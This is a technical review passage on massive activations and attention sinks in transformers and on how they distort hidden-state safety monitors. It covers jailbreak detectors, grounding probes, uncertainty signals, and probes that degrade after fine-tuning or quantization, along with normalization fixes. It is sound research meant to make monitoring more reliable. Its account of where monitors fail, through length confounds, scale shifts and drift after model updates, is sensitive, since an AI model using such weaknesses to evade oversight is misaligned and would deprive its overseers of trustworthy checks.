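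In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used ten texts and followed each model through 143,000 training steps. No model had massive activations at the start. In the middle layers, the ratio rose roughly logarithmically with time until training ended. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it typically peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined.

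One formula fits both shapes:

r(t) = A · e^(−λx) · log x + K, with x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step, and the researchers fit the other five parameters separately for each layer. If λ is zero, the ratio rises logarithmically, while a larger λ produces an early peak followed by a decline. Across 188 layers, the curves explained 98.4% of the variation on average. With five free parameters per layer, this close fit mainly shows that the ratio changes smoothly over training.

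An operator who calibrates a monitor on an intermediate checkpoint cannot correct all layers with one factor, because the ratio may still be rising in the middle layers while it falls in the first and last ones.

### How much the training recipe matters

Comparing released models cannot isolate a cause, because the models also differ in data and training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining their 7B model, changing one aspect at a time. The table gives some of their results. A head counts as having a sink if, on average, it gives more than 30% of its attention to one token in the first half of a 64-token text.

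| Change to the 7B model | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Training loss only on positions from 1,024 onwards | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Second normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Second normalization, input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
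| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Gate per attention head, computed from the hidden state | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Gate per attention head, same for every input | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |

Among models of the same size that predict text about equally well, the peak ranges from 92 to 38,470. Changes to the recipe alone produce this more than 400-fold difference, which is larger than the gap between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A low peak therefore doesn't indicate a better or worse language model.

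The normalization results support the claim that massive activations and sinks are separable. DynamicTanh applies a bounded function to each value separately, so one large value cannot shrink the others as it does under RMSNorm. With DynamicTanh, the massive activations disappeared, but more heads had a sink than before.

Gating affects both the peak and attention sinks. A gate multiplies the attention output by a learned factor. When the model computes that factor from the current hidden state, the gate can shut off a head's output, so the head no longer needs a token to absorb unwanted attention. Qiu and colleagues proposed this design in 2025. In the retrained 7B model, separate gates for each head or each dimension lowered the peak to about 200 and the share of heads with a sink to about 5%. A gate with the same value for every input halved the peak but left most sinks in place.

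But a second normalization does not always keep peaks low. The Gemma models that showed a steady rise in Owen and colleagues' study normalize both before and after each block, and Gemma 3 has the highest peaks in the survey. The learned gain may explain this, because normalization limits each value of a block's output to √d before the gain is applied but does not limit the gain. Owen and colleagues cite an investigation that traced the overflow in Gemma 3 to very large values from the output normalization.

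How much a model depends on these values is a separate question from how large they are. Owen and colleagues found that setting the massive activations to zero raised WikiText perplexity from 6.88 to 172 in Gemma-3-4B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B.

### Added biases in a larger model

In their 2024 experiment, Sun, Chen and colleagues removed massive activations from GPT-2 by adding learned key and value vectors to each attention head. Owen and colleagues confirmed that this method shrinks massive activations in GPT-2, but the modified model scored lower on a test of everyday reasoning throughout training. They then tried this and other methods on a Llama model with one billion parameters. Weight rescaling, in the table below, repeatedly adjusts the weights during training to keep their spread near a target.

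| Change to the 1B model | Largest activation | Median activation | Average accuracy on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Added key and value vectors | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| DynamicTanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Weight rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Added vectors and weight rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| DynamicTanh and weight rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

The added vectors did not lower the peak in this model. They attracted attention in layers 3 to 6, but attention then returned to the BOS token. It is unclear why the method works in GPT-2 but not here. The activation sizes come from a single short test input, so small differences between rows mean little.

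The usual definition is misleading for these results. With the added vectors, the model's peak is higher but only about 490 times the median, so the model would no longer count as having massive activations. Weight rescaling cut the peak to a sixth, but it is still about 1,200 times the median.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

The experiments above train new models, but in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) edited existing ones. They replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm calculates for each token with a fixed average, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements so it could adapt.

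In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. In the model with LayerNorm removed, it stayed between about 300 and 500 in every layer, close to the norms of other tokens. A control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm still had the jump. Without LayerNorm, a vector seven times as long as the others would enter the next block at full length, so fine-tuning favors shortening it. The fine-tuning also penalized unequal norms, but the same change occurred without the penalty.

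Most of the sinks remained, as the share of heads with one at the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

The edited models would be convenient to monitor, since the first token no longer distorts the average norm. On filtered test text, their prediction loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. But the edited GPT-2 XL failed badly on a few unusual sequences in the unfiltered collection, which pushed its average loss there to 130, though the median was about 1.1. This is a serious drawback, because unusual inputs are often the ones a safety monitor most needs to handle. The edited models were also overconfident.

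### A protected channel

If massive activations arise because one stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer, giving the answer its own channel might remove them. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested this in models with 160 and 290 million parameters. A scratch stream D lets each block write and erase, while a protected stream C only accumulates:

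C(l) = C(l−1) + c(l) · P(D(l))

Here c(l) is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map. By the end of training, the model predicts the next token from C alone.

Vemula measured outliers by averaging each dimension's magnitude over all tokens, then dividing the largest of these averages by their median. The last column compares the top dimension's magnitude at the first token with its average over all tokens.

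| Channel in the 290M models | Largest dimension relative to the median | Magnitude at the first token relative to all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Scratch stream D | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Protected stream C | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream C, stronger penalty on writing | 6.3 | 4.69 |

Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds its massive activations wherever it reads out the answer, which suggests that they serve a function. The outlier in C is smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token, and penalizing writes to C made it even more concentrated.

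The evidence for rebuilding is weak, though. The formula copies the scratch stream into C through a map that starts out as the identity, so an outlier in D would carry over without the model rebuilding it. The top dimension is indeed number 22 in both streams. The standard model is also a poor baseline. Its top dimension is hardly larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it is an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation in the usual sense. Vemula trained each model only once, and all of them are small. The experiment shows that this protected channel does not stay free of outliers, but it provides little evidence about why.

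### Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss

Qwen3.5's low peaks cannot simply reflect smaller hidden-state values overall, because the 9B model has larger ordinary values than Qwen3-8B. The family's mix of linear and full attention is one possible cause. Gated attention would be another if the released models use it, since the gated 7B models had peaks in the same range as some of the Qwen3.5 models. Qwen3.5 was also trained differently from Qwen3, and the experiments with Llama-style models show that training settings can change the peak severalfold. Chen and colleagues do not claim a cause. Identifying one would require training the same model with and without each component.

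Some large values also remain, including the peaks described earlier before the family's full-attention layers and a value of about 1,850 in the 27B version.

The hidden state in gpt-oss reaches 43,008, even though each attention head has a learned sink, an extra term in the softmax that can absorb attention without using a token. Massive activations would be unnecessary in gpt-oss if their only function were to create sinks.

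Other results make this less surprising. Vemula cites earlier work in which changing the softmax removed the attention sink but not the massive activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, the massive activations help supply a constant that the model adds to its attention output. The sink in gpt-oss adds nothing to a head's output, so gpt-oss may still need such a constant. But that need can't fully explain the result, because added key and value vectors can also supply a constant, and they didn't lower the peak in the 1B Llama model.

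The optimizer may also matter. Chen and colleagues cite work that treats Adam-type optimizers as a partial cause, which a learned sink would not remove. No experiment in the survey tests either explanation on gpt-oss.

The overall peak of gpt-oss-20b is in the output of a feed-forward block, not in the hidden states. A block can write a value larger than any in the residual stream if it partly cancels an existing value of the opposite sign. Chen and colleagues plot this peak but don't state its size, so it is uncertain whether a float16 log of block outputs would overflow.

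## Published detectors: how they handle hidden-state scale

Published detectors that read hidden states differ in how they treat size. Two papers measure size directly. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) compares hidden-state norms for ordinary prompts with those for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) tests whether the words a model uses to describe its own processing track the size of its hidden states.

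Three others correct for scale. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026, *Grounding Probes*) and Badu (2026, *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*) try to detect false or unsupported statements. Chen (2026, *Lingtai*) tracks a model's uncertainty, and Duan (2026, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*) tests safety monitors after the underlying model has changed. In the table, "not stated" means only that the paper does not describe the step.

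| Detector | Tokens read | Pooling | Scale correction | Controls for length and format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadali and Papalexakis | All prompt positions, with padding | Average over prompts at each position | Logarithm, for display | Not stated |
| Dadfar | Generated tokens | Maximum and variability over the run | Not stated | Ordinary texts, common words, length in one test |
| Badu | Generated tokens | Average of token scores | Layer normalization | Changes of style and wording; length not stated |
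| Rathmayr and colleagues | Response tokens | Average | Per-dimension standardization | Comparison within length groups |
| Chen | Prompt and generated tokens | One value per token | Cosine similarity; centring when comparing texts | Position, token type, problem |
| Duan | Last prompt token | None | Not stated | Prompts from one template kept in the same split; length not stated |

### Size maps of jailbreak prompts

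Kadali and Papalexakis ran benign and jailbreak prompts through eight models, including versions of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They calculated each token's norm at every layer, averaged the norms at each position across the prompts in each class, and took the logarithm. The resulting maps for the two classes looked broadly similar, especially in Llama and Mistral, but subtracting one from the other left consistent local deviations. They interpret these as small, structured changes that jailbreaks cause in the model's processing.

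Prompt length could produce the same deviations. The researchers padded the prompts to a common length, but the paper does not state which side they padded or whether the averages exclude the padding. If the padding follows the text, the map compares words from the longer class with padding from the shorter one at late positions. If the padding comes first, the position of the first token and its massive activations depends on prompt length, so the map partly reflects the distribution of prompt lengths.

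Averaging before taking the logarithm also magnifies rare spikes. Suppose ordinary tokens have a norm of 1, and 5 of 100 jailbreak prompts have a spike token with norm 100 at position 20. The average norm at that position is 5.95 for the jailbreak prompts and 1 for benign prompts without a spike. Taking logarithms first would reduce this sixfold difference to 26%. Mistral would produce such spikes at the first full stop if it ran without a BOS token, but the paper does not state whether it did.

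The first column of the map can serve as a simple check. The difference there must be zero if every prompt starts with the same BOS token and padding comes last, because that token can attend only to itself and so has the same hidden state in both classes. A fuller test would match the classes for length, mask the padding and the spike tokens, and redraw the map.

The detector arranges hidden states in an array of prompts, positions and dimensions, without using the map. It approximates the array with 20 components and classifies each prompt by how much each component contributes to it. Such approximations usually minimize squared error, so a few huge values could dominate the components unless the data were rescaled first. The paper does not state whether they were. The classifier already separated the classes well in early layers. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that the model encodes adversarial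 intent soon after the embedding, but the prompt's length and layout are available just as early. A classifier given only the prompt's length and punctuation would show how much these contribute. Attention sinks cannot be the whole explanation, because the method also worked on Mamba, a model without attention.

They also used the classifier to intervene in a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. Skipping every layer with a predicted jailbreak probability above 0.7 stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts. However, they counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent output as a successful defence. A classifier that recognized jailbreaks by their length would trigger the same skipping, and skipping the step-up layer might break the model simply by removing its massive activations. The test jailbreaks came from the same collection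 as the training jailbreaks, so the test could not show whether the classifier relied on a format cue specific to that collection.

### Peak size over generated text

Dadfar asked Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B to write 1,000 numbered observations of what happens inside them when they process the question "what are you?". Dadfar recorded the norm of every generated token at one early layer, then calculated the maximum, standard deviation and autocorrelation of the series. Autocorrelation measures how closely each norm resembles the one before it. The table gives their correlations with word counts over 50 self-descriptions and over 25 ordinary texts that use the same words.

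| Model and word group | Property of the norms | Correlation in self-descriptions | Correlation in ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "surge" | Maximum | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Llama, "loop" | Autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, "resonance" | Maximum | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, "mirror" | Strength of slow variation | 0.62 | −0.09 |

Reading only generated tokens excludes the BOS token, the template markers around the prompt and the prompt's full stops. It does not exclude spike tokens that arise later, such as secondary sinks, and a single one can determine the maximum over tokens.

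In Llama, massive activations do not explain the result for "surge". The maximum norm averaged 3.04 in ordinary texts about electrical surges and 2.59 in texts about crowds. No single value can exceed the norm of its vector, so with about five texts per topic, one value above 100 would have raised the average to at least 20. Length is also an unlikely cause, since controlling for it lowered the correlation in ordinary texts only from 0.60 to 0.58. Dadfar accepts that this correlation is not specific to self-description.

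Qwen is a harder case because Dadfar read layer 8, and Shi and colleagues found that massive activations emerge at layer 5 in this model. A single generated spike token could therefore set the maximum for a whole run. The correlation for "resonance" fell from 0.54 to 0.30 without outlying runs, and was 0.31 when calculated on ranks, which suggests that a few extreme runs contributed much of it. Recording which token produced each maximum, and which dimensions held its largest values, would show whether spike tokens set the maxima.

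Longer runs also have larger maxima by chance. If norms were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean in 3,000 tokens and 4.1 in 30,000. Longer runs also contain more of every word. Dadfar did not adjust the main correlations for length, arguing that deeper self-examination produces more text. But ten common control words, such as "the" and "system", correlated with Llama's maximum norm at no more than 0.30, so length explains the main correlations only partly, if at all.

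The claim about "loop" depends on the layout of the text. The word "pull", the prompt's name for one numbered observation, correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as the "loop" words. A run of many short, similar items could score high on both word counts and have a regular series of norms. The ordinary texts, such as essays on roller coasters, differed in both topic and layout.

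The difference between 0.44 in 50 runs and 0.05 in 25 is also weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. The difference for "mirror" is much clearer. A long numbered list about something else would be a better control. Dadfar had models write 1,500 numbered observations of a forest, but did so in the part of the study that used closed models, whose hidden states were not accessible.

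### What normalization and centring were worth

Badu's detector, PoP, applies layer normalization to a generated token's hidden states and then measures how much they change between adjacent layers. Badu measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, PoP reached 0.755 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.689 without the normalization.

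Norm growth alone does not explain the loss of 0.066, because PoP measures the change between layers by cosine distance, which does not depend on vector length. Subtracting the mean also changes little when the mean is close to zero, as it is in Llama-3-8B. The normalization could still help in two other ways. Its learned gain can shrink outlier dimensions, and the normalized states also enter a part of the detector that combines all layers and depends on their scale. The ablation does not separate these effects.

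Badu lists norm growth as a baseline, but the results table gives no score for it. The test set is also small, with about 123 questions (15% of the data). If half the answers are correct, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.04. Testing both versions on the same answers gives their difference a smaller standard error than that, but the difference of 0.066 is still a rough estimate from one author's implementation.

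Chen compares each token's hidden state with the hidden states of named concepts, 161 for programming and 1,552 for mathematics, and uses the variance of these similarities as the signal. The raw similarities are nearly uniform. On one set of programming problems, the effective number of active concepts was about 160 out of 161, whether or not the model was certain of the next token. Chen therefore subtracts the average similarity to each concept before comparing whole texts.

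Chen's results do not isolate the value of this centring. In one test, the method had to match a new answer with the model's stored answer to the same prompt. It succeeded in 8.5% of cases with centring and the full text, and in 21.3% without centring and with only the first half of the text. A second random seed gave 7.4% and 10.6%. Either centring or the inclusion of the second half of the text might have made matching worse.

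Chen also tested a statistic from the naive log, the variance over all 3,584 dimensions of a token's hidden state in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Its rank correlation with uncertainty about the next token, computed within each problem and then averaged, was 0.387, compared with 0.284 for the concept signal. A massive activation on the first token cannot produce this correlation, because ranking makes it count as only one token among many. Prompt tokens might contribute, since the analysis pools them with answer tokens and the two groups could differ in both hidden-state size and predictability. When Chen used only answer tokens, the correlation for the concept signal weakened but stayed positive. The naive variance thus seems to partly reflect uncertainty, though an uncertain model is not necessarily behaving unsafely.

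### When a linear probe can ignore a large dimension

A linear probe multiplies each dimension of a hidden state by a learned weight, then sums the results and adds a constant. If a dimension is large but the same in every input, the constant can cancel it. If a dimension varies for reasons unrelated to the label, the probe can give it a weight of zero. Norms and cosine similarities allow neither adjustment, because their formulas fix how much each dimension counts.

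Standardization changes the result of training a linear probe with L2 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights to limit overfitting. It does not change what the probe can express, because dividing a dimension by 100 has the same effect as dividing its weight by 100. Rathmayr and colleagues, for example, combine their standardization, projection and classifier into a single set of weights on the raw hidden state.

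Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 141, as the largest activation in LLaMA-2-7B does, and another has 0.5. To move the score by one unit per standard deviation, the large dimension needs a weight of 0.007 and the ordinary one a weight of 2, so the L2 penalty on the ordinary dimension is about 80,000 times as high. If both are equally informative, the probe will rely almost entirely on the large one, and it will also fit chance correlations in that dimension with almost no penalty. Rathmayr and colleagues standardize for this reason.

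A small sample makes it harder for the probe to learn which dimensions to ignore. With fewer examples than dimensions, many sets of weights usually fit the labels perfectly, and the penalty favours those that use large dimensions. Even a small leftover weight matters if the input changes. In LLaMA-2-7B, dimension 1415 is near zero at most tokens but about 800 at the first full stop. If a probe trained on ordinary tokens gave this dimension a weight of 0.01, its score would change by about 8 at that full stop, enough to move a predicted probability from 2% to 98%.

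*Grounding Probes* shows that standardization alone does not prevent overfitting. Its probe predicts whether a source text supports another model's answer to a question. An "observer" model processes the source text, question and answer without generating anything. The probe averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens, which leaves out the first token and the source text, then standardizes the 2,048 to 5,120 dimensions. The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 labelled answers and tested it on 2,700.

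| Probe on standardized hidden states | Test AUROC across four observers |
|---|---|
| All dimensions, default regularization | 0.786–0.851 |
| 512 principal components, default regularization | 0.879–0.894 |
| All dimensions, tuned regularization | 0.886–0.900 |

With default regularization and all dimensions, the probe on the largest observer reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but 0.801 on the test data. Reducing the number of components or tuning the penalty closed most of this gap. The ablations in the main text do not include a probe without standardization, so they do not show how much standardization affected performance.

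The choice of tokens mattered too. In a separate comparison with 5,000 training examples, averaging over the response gave 0.733 to 0.803, while reading only its second-to-last token gave 0.632 to 0.703. Reading the last prompt token gave only about 0.52, as expected, because that token comes before the answer the probe has to judge.

### Controls for length and position

A probe that handles differences in scale can still learn the length of the text. In the data used by Rathmayr and colleagues, response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664. When they compared only responses from the same tenth of the length distribution, the AUROC of the best probe fell from 0.894 to 0.881. Length therefore explains little of this probe's performance, although the test does not control for other features of format.

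A similar control removed the apparent signal in Chen's work. An earlier analysis had seemed to detect coding errors before the model wrote them, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81 and 0.84. That analysis compared the points where failing programs departed from the reference solution with unmatched positions in passing programs. In 84% of the failing runs, the departure came at the first generated token, so a classifier could separate the two groups by position alone.

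Chen repeated the analysis on 163 programs, giving passing runs comparison points drawn from the same distribution of positions. The concept signal's AUROC was 0.619 at the end of the prompt, below the 0.642 for prompt length alone. At the point of departure it was 0.494, about chance. The audit covers one code model and one signal, so other signals might still predict errors. It is still the clearest case here of a control that changed the conclusion, and rescaling the hidden states would not have revealed the problem.

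### Monitors left unchanged after a model update

A probe's weights fit the model it was trained on, but operators often compress or fine-tune a model after deployment. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts that the model should refuse, then updated the models without changing the probes. The study completed 2,520 comparisons across twelve kinds of update, six layers and five training subsamples.

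Quantization stores or computes a model's numbers at lower precision. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, which an operator can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. AUC in the table means AUROC.

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
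| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Fine-tuning was far more damaging than quantization. Merging made almost no difference, so the damage came from the new weights rather than how the operator served them. QLoRA and LoRA are harder to compare, because QLoRA used only a safety adapter while the LoRA rows average over safety, privacy and general instruction training. The comparisons are not independent, since many differ only in the layer or training subsample, and they cover only two models.

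AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for the personal-data monitor, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. The personal-data probes started from a lower median AUC (0.85, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for the others), so they were closer to the 0.70 limit.

AUC understates the practical damage. The high-stakes monitor's median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive cases it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 0.117. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so if an update made every activation 20% larger, AUC would stay the same while a fixed alarm threshold became wrong. The measured drops must therefore come from changes that differ between inputs. An operator would have to check thresholds separately, even after quantization.

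Rathmayr and colleagues, however, saw AUROC drop by 0.02 to 0.16 when they accidentally trained their probes at one numerical precision and ran them at another during development. Their probes average over a response while Duan's read one token, but neither paper tests whether this difference explains the conflicting results. A probe that still works after one change of precision could fail after another.

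In most cases the updated model still contained the information the probe needed. Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tested a repair that needs no new labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map met Duan's criterion in all of them by recovering at least half the lost AUC or returning it to above 0.70. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the monitors worse, as expected if the repair depends on a real correspondence between the models.

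The paper does not state whether the activations were standardized or how much their size changed. A simpler repair would recalculate each dimension's mean and standard deviation on the updated model and keep the probe's weights fixed. If that recovered most of the lost AUC, changes in scale would be the main cause. If only the full map worked, fine-tuning must have mixed the dimensions or rotated the directions the probe uses.

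## Methods for excluding and normalizing, with a worked example

Each correction to a hidden-state log acts mainly on one axis. Masks and medians correct across tokens, standardization across dimensions, and baselines across layers. A model with several artefacts therefore needs several corrections, applied in the right order.

Much of the practical experience comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. Training minimizes a squared error, which a few huge values can dominate just as they dominate a variance.

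Below, h_t is the hidden state of token t at one layer, h_ti is its value in dimension i, and T is the number of tokens.

### Leaving tokens out

A mask can go by position, by norm or by similarity to the first token:

- position: drop the first k tokens and any special tokens
- norm: drop t if ‖h_t‖ > c · median(‖h_1‖, …, ‖h_T‖)
- similarity: drop t if cos(h_t, h_1) > 0.95

All three target spike tokens. Delisle and Tan tested the first kind by measuring the share of a middle layer's variance along the strongest direction, using texts of up to 128 tokens.

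| Model | All tokens | Without position 0 | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS token | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with BOS token | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS token | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

A position mask is predictable and takes little compute, but it worked in Llama only with a BOS token and barely worked in Pythia or Qwen. In Gemma, the shorter texts probably had padding in front, which would move the BOS token away from position 0. The mask should therefore count positions from the first non-padding token.

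A norm mask finds spike tokens at any position. The developers of Qwen Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Qwen models, dropped tokens with extreme norms but did not publish their cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3-8B-Base. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed about 0.8% of tokens, or roughly one per 128-token text, and the strongest direction's share fell from over 99% to under 3%. At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs reduced the share from 75% to 8%, but the highest removed no tokens, presumably because ordinary tokens' norms have grown by then and the spike stands out less.

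The norm mask also deletes real anomalies, such as the long runs of one word described earlier. Anything an operator fits on masked data works only on masked data. Delisle and Tan trained an autoencoder for GPT-2 without the high-norm tokens. It was about as accurate as the standard one on ordinary tokens, but when they included the high-norm tokens, its error outside the strongest direction was 77 times the variance outside that direction.

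The similarity mask can catch a sink whose norm is only moderately large, but it fails if the first token is ordinary or if unrelated tokens are already very similar.

Sinks without massive activations escape all three masks. Finding them requires attention weights, which many fast implementations never store. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* uses the score

s_k = (a_kk + a_(k+1)k + … + a_Tk) / (T − k + 1)

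where a_tk is the attention that token t gives to token k, averaged over heads. Dividing by the number of tokens that can see token k makes the score far less dependent on text length than a total would be. For the last few tokens it averages over very few values and is best ignored.

### Rescaling or dropping dimensions

Per-dimension standardization replaces each value with

z_ti = (h_ti − μ_i) / s_i

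where μ_i and s_i are the mean and standard deviation of dimension i in a reference sample. This corrects outlier dimensions and, as earlier sections showed, can restore a similarity score or a participation ratio. Reblitz-Richardson recommends a reference sample with the same format and token position as the data, and without sink tokens.

The last condition matters a great deal. Suppose a dimension has a standard deviation of 0.4 at ordinary tokens but a value of 2,622 at one reference token in a hundred. Its standard deviation over the whole sample is about 261, so standardization shrinks a typical ordinary deviation from 0.4 to 0.0015. This leaves almost none of the dimension's variation at the tokens the operator wants to monitor.

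Nearly constant dimensions cause the opposite problem. If s_i is 0.001 and the dimension shifts by 0.1, z_ti is 100, and its square exceeds the sum of the squares of 4,095 ordinary dimensions. Rounding alone can cause such a shift, since bfloat16 represents numbers between 128 and 256 only in steps of 1. Setting a floor on s_i helps, for instance by raising any s_i below a tenth of the median standard deviation to that threshold. A tiny constant added to prevent division by zero is too small to help.

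Standardizing an input's activations using only that input's own statistics removes the magnitude that a size monitor measures. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) standardized each recorded dimension of GPT-2 Medium within each 256-token run, to study patterns over time rather than magnitude. If every value in such a run grew by 10%, the standardized values would not change.

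Autoencoder training usually uses stored statistics instead. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) computes them from 50,000 activations in 64-bit precision, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) computes them from the first batch of stored hidden states. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) standardizes with training-set statistics, but keeps the original scale in its main experiments that write activations back into the model. These examples show that the practice is common, but they don't show that it is the best choice for safety monitoring.

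Stored statistics are no longer valid once the model changes, even if only its numerical precision changes. Rathmayr and colleagues require users of their probe to keep the original precision and prompt template.

The alternative is to drop any dimension with more than 5% of the total variance, that is, if

s_i² / (s_1² + … + s_d²) > 0.05

At most 19 dimensions can exceed this limit. Dropping them leaves the other dimensions on their original scale and doesn't magnify noise, but it loses all the information they contain. It also does little if thirty dimensions hold 3% each. The operator should fix the list in advance, because a dimension near the limit could otherwise be logged one week and dropped the next.

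A related method subtracts the mean and removes whole directions instead of single dimensions. With v₁ as the unit vector of the strongest direction, removing it gives

h′_t = (h_t − μ) − (v₁ · (h_t − μ)) v₁

Choosing how many directions to remove is hard. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top seven of 768, following a rule of thumb of one per hundred dimensions. This usually brought similarity scores closer to human ratings, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one worked better in RoBERTa, but no number helped significantly in GPT-2's last layer.

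The list of large dimensions is useful even if the operator never drops them. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used a probe to find the 1% of dimensions that best predicted whether a model would answer correctly. Setting them to zero in layer 5 of a model based on Qwen2.5-7B cut its accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 1.2%, while zeroing random dimensions left it at 74.4%. They caution that the chosen dimensions may overlap with those that have large magnitudes. Since the step-up blocks of Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 4 and 5, and zeroing massive activations can break a model whatever they encode, that overlap could explain much of the drop in accuracy. Comparing the probe's dimensions with the list of large ones would be a quick way to check for overlap.

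### Medians and trimmed means

The median token norm, used earlier for LLaMA-2-7B, limits the influence of spike tokens without identifying them. So does a trimmed mean, which sorts the norms, discards a fraction α from each end and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (n_(g+1) + … + n_(T−g)) / (T − 2g), where g is αT rounded down

Here n_(1) to n_(T) are the sorted norms. The trimmed mean uses more of the data than the median, but it is robust only to as many spikes as it trims. In the ten-token LLaMA-2-7B input used earlier, two tokens have norms of about 3,044 and 933, and the other eight have norms of 25.6. Trimming 10% from each end removes only the larger spike and gives a mean of 139, while trimming 20% removes both spikes and gives 25.6.

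Neither average corrects for an outlier dimension, which inflates every token's norm. Both can also miss a signal confined to one or two tokens, so it is useful to also report a high percentile of the norms after masking.

The same idea makes reference statistics more robust. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026), which deals with time series rather than language models, scales features by their median and median absolute deviation. With this scaling, a few spike tokens left in the reference sample by mistake would barely change the reference statistics.

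### Normalizing each token

A monitor can apply the RMSNorm formula given at the start to its log, without the learned gain. Every token's vector then has the same length, so spike tokens no longer outweigh the others. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the strongest direction accounted for 64% of the variance after the last layer but only 6% after the model's final normalization, though the learned gain may have contributed to the drop.

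The drawback is that the norm becomes constant, so the log can only record direction. The lost information may matter little to the model's own computation. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) swapped either the directions or the norms of random pairs of tokens, and swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping norms. The norm could still be useful for monitoring, as a symptom.

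As in LLaMA-2-7B, RMSNorm leaves the large values dominant within a spike token. An outlier dimension also keeps its share of every ordinary token.

Subtracting a contaminated mean before normalizing can increase an autoencoder's error. In Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan subtracted the average hidden state and then scaled every token's vector to the same length, also subtracting each token's own mean over dimensions. Outside the strongest direction, the autoencoder's error rose from 32% to 47% of the variance. Spike tokens may have pulled the average hidden state away from the ordinary tokens, as in the earlier matrix-entropy example, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

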